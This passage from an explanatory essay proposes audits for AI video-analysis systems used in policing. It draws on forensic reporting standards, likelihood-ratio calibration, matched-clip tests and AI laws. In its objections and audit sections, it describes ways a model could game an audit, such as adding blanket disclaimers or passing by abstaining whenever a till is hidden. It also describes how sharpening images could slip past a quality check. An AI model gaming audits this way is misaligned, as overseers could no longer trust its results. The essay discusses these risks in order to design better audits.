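England has a similar gap, because police can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion, well before a court considers *Atkins* or the presumption about computers. Alvi Choudhury spent almost ten hours in custody without any court examining the match. People can sue afterwards, as he, Dillon and Lipps are doing. American officers may have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law, and courts have still issued few rulings on face searches that could establish it.

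Rule 707 would not have changed the decision to issue Dillon's warrant, because even the revised draft covers only evidence "presented at trial". The Detroit and Indiana bans on arrests based only on a face search and a photo line-up do apply while police are deciding whether to arrest someone.

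## Turning evidentiary standards into training targets and audits

Courts usually examine a system's conclusion long after an arrest, if at all. Developers and auditors can apply similar demands before anyone relies on the software. Forensic laboratories already meet many of these demands when people interpret evidence. The table separates existing practice from proposals to extend it to AI systems that read video. No law or standard described below requires the proposals in this form.

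| Legal demand | Existing practice | Proposed target or test for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient facts or data | Examiners decline to compare pictures that are too poor | No identity claim below a tested quality limit |
| Known error rate | Laboratories test methods on cases with known answers | False positives for each resolution, angle, lighting level and demographic group |
| No expert opinion on a defendant's intent | Experts leave legal questions to the court | An output format with no place for motive, emotion or guilt |
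| Cross-examination | Experts disclose their data, reasoning and limitations | Cited frames, listed alternatives, frozen versions and complete logs |
| Reliable application to the case | Laboratories validate methods under realistic conditions | Matched clips that show or hide the decisive moment |

### Forensic reporting standards

The main international standard is ISO 21043, whose five parts follow the forensic process from the scene to the courtroom (NIST, *ISO 21043 Standards*). Part 4, on interpretation, covers opinions from statistical models as well as from people (ISO, *Forensic sciences*, 2025). It requires laboratories to document their methods of interpretation and to record and justify any deviation. It recommends, but does not require, that validation studies support those methods. Part 5 sets rules for clear, complete and impartial reports. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic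 sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) favour reproducible methods that laboratories have validated under the conditions of real cases.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has a guideline on evaluative reporting, in which a scientist weighs findings under two competing accounts. According to *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, the guideline requires a numerical probability and allows no assessment if the scientist cannot assign a likelihood ratio. Applied strictly to the shop clip, it would rule out any opinion on whether the customer was stealing or forgot to pay, because nobody has measured how often forgetful customers behave that way.

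The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, is more flexible. Experts with no structured data may express a ratio in words if they disclose that it rests only on experience. Those with limited data give an order of magnitude beside a phrase from a fixed scale. On that scale, a ratio between about 1 and 3 means the observations "do not assist" in choosing between the two accounts. With the made-up ratio of 1.5 for theft, an expert would therefore report that the footage doesn't help to decide, rather than that it weakly supports theft.

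*Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) describes a similar shift in guidance on comparing faces, from declaring a match to reporting a likelihood ratio.

The verbal scales that facial examiners use may overstate the strength of the evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) uses the spread of many examiners' answers to calculate a likelihood ratio for each pair of faces. For one pair, 30 of 57 examiners reported strong support for the faces being the same person, but the calculated ratio was about 27. Some published scales reserve "strong support" for ratios of at least 1,000. In ENFSI's proficiency tests, typically three-quarters of examiners chose a phrase that implied stronger evidence than the calculated ratio did.

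Some of those tests used deliberately difficult pairs, and ratios in another test reached 506, so the figures will not apply to every case. But training a model to imitate examiners' reports could teach it to exaggerate in the same way.

### Setting a minimum image quality

A limit based only on pixel count would miss other causes of error. *Prioritising quality* reviewed 400 face comparisons, each between one target image and ten photographs. With standard CCTV, 21 of 100 comparisons produced a false positive, compared with 1 of 95 when the camera was at eye level. Analogue CCTV produced only 2 false positives in 130 comparisons, but examiners wrongly rejected a match in 85. Bad footage can cause wrongful or missed identifications, so a limit meant to protect innocent people has to be based on the false positive rate for that type of camera.

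Under the UK Regulator's guidance, an expert should advise that a method may be unable to address the question if the likelihood ratio would be about 1 whatever the examiner observed. A developer could find a similar limit for a face search program by testing it on progressively worse pictures of people whose identities are known. For pictures below that limit, the program would return "image too poor to compare" instead of a name. The same degraded pictures could be used to train a vision-language model to decline.

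The quality check has to use the original picture. In *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024) ran faces through CodeFormer, an AI program that sharpens them. The sharpened faces received higher quality scores, but the likelihood ratios became less reliable. An operator could therefore get a bad picture past an automatic check by sharpening it first. Geradts and colleagues report that existing guidelines call for an untouched original and a log of every processing step.

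A limit on identity claims should still let the system report visible differences between the suspect and the person in the footage. A picture too blurred to identify a man may show that his forearms have no tattoos. If the suspect's arms are covered in tattoos, as Michael Oliver's were, withholding that observation would harm an innocent person.

### How many clips an error rate needs

Measuring error rates separately for each condition takes many clips. If a system makes no false positives on *n* clips that contain nothing it should flag, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. An auditor therefore needs about 300 error-free clips to show that the rate is below 1 percent. Doing this for all 72 combinations of three resolutions, three camera angles, two lighting levels and four demographic groups would take about 21,600 clips. Confirming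 a rate as low as the 0.04 percent measured for white faces on the UK police database would take about 7,500 clips for that group alone.

Few police forces could pay for all this. An auditor with a limited budget could start with the conditions where the system is most likely to fail, such as footage from a ceiling camera at night, and with the groups that had the highest error rates in earlier tests. A system should not pass on its overall average alone. Suppose it wrongly flags 9 of 9,000 daytime clips and 100 of 1,000 night-time clips. Its overall false positive rate is 1.1 percent, but its night-time rate is 10 percent.

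### Validating likelihood ratios

A system that reports likelihood ratios also needs to be tested for calibration, because its ratios may be too large or too small. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025), which infers people's activities from phone data, explains that a ratio of 20 should turn up 20 times as often when the first explanation is true as when its rival is.

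Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, combines in one score how well calibrated a system is and how well it tells the two explanations apart. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1, favoring neither explanation, scores 1.

Suppose three programs compare ten pairs of pictures of the same person and ten pairs of pictures of different people. All three make the same two mistakes, rejecting one same-person pair and accepting one different-person pair. A "match" is therefore nine times as common among the same-person pairs, so the correct likelihood ratio is 9 for a match and 1/9 for a non-match. The programs differ only in the strength of evidence they report.

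| Ratio reported for a match | Ratio reported for a non-match | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/9 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1.33 |

For the first program, the penalty is log₂(1 + 1/9), or 0.15, for each of the nine accepted true pairs and log₂(1 + 9), or 3.32, for the rejected one. The average is 0.47 for the true pairs and the same for the false pairs. The program that reports 1,000 is right on 18 of the 20 pairs but does no better than one that gives no information, and the program that reports 10,000 does worse.

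Developers can train a system directly on Cllr. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that this measure is the cross-entropy loss, a standard training objective in machine learning, calculated with even prior odds. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on Cllr improved performance by 30 percent over a conventionally fitted model.

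Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues tested three face recognition programs on 17 surveillance video comparisons from a 2015 proficiency test. Cllr was close to 1 for ArcFace and 0.8 for Facenet. QMagFace scored 0.26 when the researchers weighted frames by quality, and the 18 human participants scored 0.46. The best setting for QMagFace reached 0.13, but that probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers tried many settings on the same few comparisons. All three programs are old by the standards of late 2026.

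Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues used calibration pictures to convert scores into likelihood ratios, and got better ratios when those pictures shared attributes such as pose with the test images than when they were chosen at random. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) likewise advises that validation data should resemble the case as closely as possible. Validating a program on passport photographs therefore does not justify using it to assign a ratio to a face from a shop's ceiling camera.

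Validation data for claims about motive hardly exist, which is a practical reason, besides the legal one, to keep motive out of the output.

### An output format without motives

Developers could give a system separate fields for visible events, identity, actions and missing evidence, but none for motive, emotion or guilt. The Forensic Science Regulator already requires human experts to make a similar distinction between what somebody did and whether it was a crime, and advises in its guidance that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers." *Forensic Facial Comparison* describes a stricter rule in Australia, where facial-comparison experts must present their evidence in purely descriptive terms, and warns that the descriptions can still be suggestive.

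Even without a field labelled "motive", a model could still write "conceals" under "visible events". The Regulator lists "pushed" and "shoved", and "coughed" and "spat", as pairs of verbs that may mean different things to a court. Developers could use DPO, the preference method described earlier, to train a model to prefer "puts the box in a bag" to "conceals the box". They should also include clips of torn security tags, so that the model learns to report evidence relevant to intent without stating the intent.

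An auditor could give the model's description to people who have not seen the video and ask what they think the person intended. Another group would answer the same question after reading a neutral description by a trained examiner. If many more readers of the model's version suspected theft, its wording would be adding something the examiner had left out. A list of forbidden words would be a poor audit, because a description can imply guilt in too many ways for a list to cover.

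The format also needs an entry for insufficient evidence. Shill (2026), in *Detection of Hate and Threat in Digital Forensics*, built a system that checks whether an image comes with text before choosing its method, which is a sensible way to avoid inventing missing context. But the system then scores ten fixed labels, including "Criminal Admission or Description" and "Neutral or Contextual Content", and none of them means that the evidence is insufficient.

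### Records that can answer a lawyer's questions

A model's later explanation may not describe how it reached its first answer, so each claim in the original output should cite the frames that support it. An auditor can test the citations by removing those frames and asking the question again. If the model still makes the same claim, the claim probably did not depend on the cited frames.

The output should also list other explanations. The UK Regulator expects experts to weigh mutually exclusive accounts, and advises against writing that findings are "consistent with" the prosecution's account when the defence has not given one. For the shop clip, a system could note that the person may have paid before the recording began or at the till, which is out of view.

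Test results apply only to the version tested, so a police force should keep that version available and repeat the tests after an update. The log should contain the original file, the frames the model received, the prompt, the settings and every answer. Discarded answers matter because a user can ask repeatedly until the model produces a useful one. If a model writes "conceals" in one run out of five, a detective who runs it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that word at least once.

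A log is also of limited use once the footage is deleted. New York police keep body-camera recordings categorised as "Arrest" for five years and most others for 39 months, according to NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026). Auditing a description after those periods would require an exception to keep the footage longer.

### A worked audit with matched clips

TRAPSBench used matched pairs of simulated videos to distinguish supported answers from guesses. An auditor could apply the same design to staged thefts. Suppose actors perform 200 scenes in a real shop, paying for a box in half of them and leaving with it unpaid in the other half. The auditor makes two clips of each scene, one that shows the till and one that masks it.

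The system then answers the question "Did the person pay for the box?" The answer is yes or no when the till is visible, but when the till is masked, the only supported answer is that the clip does not show whether the person paid. A correct guess about a masked clip still counts as an unsupported claim.

The results below are invented. "Missed" includes clips on which the system refused to answer.

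| System | Unsupported claims (200 masked clips) | Unpaid exits missed (100 visible clips) | Paying customers accused (100 visible clips) | Needless refusals (200 visible clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses freely | 150 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Refuses often | 4 | 60 | 1 | 110 |
| Abstains selectively | 16 | 12 | 3 | 14 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the wrong system first if it gave one point for each correct yes or no and nothing for abstaining. The system that guesses freely would get 188 points on the visible clips and, if half of its guesses about the masked clips were right, another 75, for a score of 66 percent. The system that abstains selectively would score only 47 percent. The matched clips show that the higher score came largely from claims about a till that the system could not see.

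The system that guesses freely misses the fewest unpaid exits. A shop with a clear view of every till might accept its slightly higher rate of false accusations if staff always checked the till records first. The matched clips show this trade-off, which a single score would hide.

A developer could pass a simple version of this audit by teaching the model to abstain whenever it cannot see a till. The auditor should add clips in which the till is hidden but an assistant hands over a receipt at the door, and clips in which the till is visible but a passer-by blocks the view of the payment. Different actors should play the same scenes, so that differences in the model's answers between demographic groups do not come from differences in behaviour. The auditor should also repeat the test with leading questions such as "Why did he steal it?", and keep the clips out of the developer's training data.

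Auditors can use staged clips to work around the lack of reliable data on intent. To measure unsupported claims about motive, they need to know only whether a clip contains evidence of motive, not what anyone really intended. If it contains none, any motive the system states is an error. Reviewers may still disagree about whether a torn tag is evidence of motive, so auditors should report those clips separately.

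The numbers also need a margin of error. With 16 unsupported claims in 200 clips, the true rate could plausibly be between 5 and 13 percent. Real thieves may also behave differently from actors, so a system that passes should also be tested on ordinary footage before anyone uses its output to stop people.

### The EU's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these steps compulsory. Its high-risk category includes most systems that identify people at a distance or recognise emotions, and systems that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record the time of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Two competent people must separately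 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may exempt police from this rule as disproportionate.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the postponement that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

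The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not set a maximum false positive rate or specify when a system must abstain. A program that flags "possible theft" from movement alone may fall outside the high-risk list if a shop uses it without identifying customers or inferring their emotions.

### State laws on AI-drafted police reports

American states have started by regulating written reports. Since May 2025, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has required a disclaimer on police records written with generative AI. The author must also certify that they checked the record for accuracy.

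California's Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, goes further. Police must name each AI program used in a report, and the officer must sign to confirm the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it processed. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

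Keeping the AI's first draft addresses a complaint from the digital rights group EFF that report-writing tools obscure which passages came from the software. If the final report says a man "concealed" a box, a defence lawyer can find out whether that word came from the AI or the officer.

The California law doesn't require an error rate, the wording of the prompt or a link between each sentence and a moment in the recording. Its definition covers reports drafted from body-worn or in-car cameras and from officers' dictation, so an AI summary of a shop's CCTV may not be covered. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) advises police forces in other states to prepare for similar rules. It also describes a Texas law that, with limited exceptions, bars government bodies from using AI to identify people from biometric data without consent.

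### Objections to auditing by legal standards

An audit measures how a system performs on average, but courts decide individual cases. Police could not have determined from a low error rate whether Robert Dillon was the man in the restaurant. Aggadi and colleagues faced a related criticism of their earlier work on firearms examiners, that results pooled from many examiners may not represent any individual examiner.

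The objection is right that an audit cannot settle a case, but an audit can show that a system should not make a certain kind of claim from a certain kind of footage. This matters because few cases reach trial. Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson warns in AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that nobody may get the chance to check an AI-written report against what happened.

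A model might also learn admissible wording without learning better judgement. It could add "the clip does not show intent" to every answer, or stop using the word "suspicious" while still sending the same customers to the top of a guard's queue. Testing it on matched clips, with and without evidence of intent, would reveal the first problem because the disclaimer would appear in both cases. An auditor would have to examine the alerts as well as the text to find the second. If adding a hood to an otherwise identical scene moves a customer up the queue, the model is still inferring suspicion from clothing, even if its description is neutral.

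Trial standards could also be too strict for an emergency. If a school waited for a validated likelihood ratio before reacting to a possible gun, people might die. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance allows for a different standard because it separates evaluative opinions from investigative ones, which offer possible explanations without measuring their strength. A gun alert could count as investigative and read "possible gun, could be a bag or phone, not yet checked", with the picture attached.

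That wording takes no longer to send than "gun detected", and logging the alert automatically adds no delay. The image quality requirement is the one to relax, since a blurred gun may still be a gun. The false positive rate still matters because it affects how armed officers should approach the person. At Kenwood High School, the principal might have seen that the safety office had already cancelled the alert if it had displayed a continually updated status.
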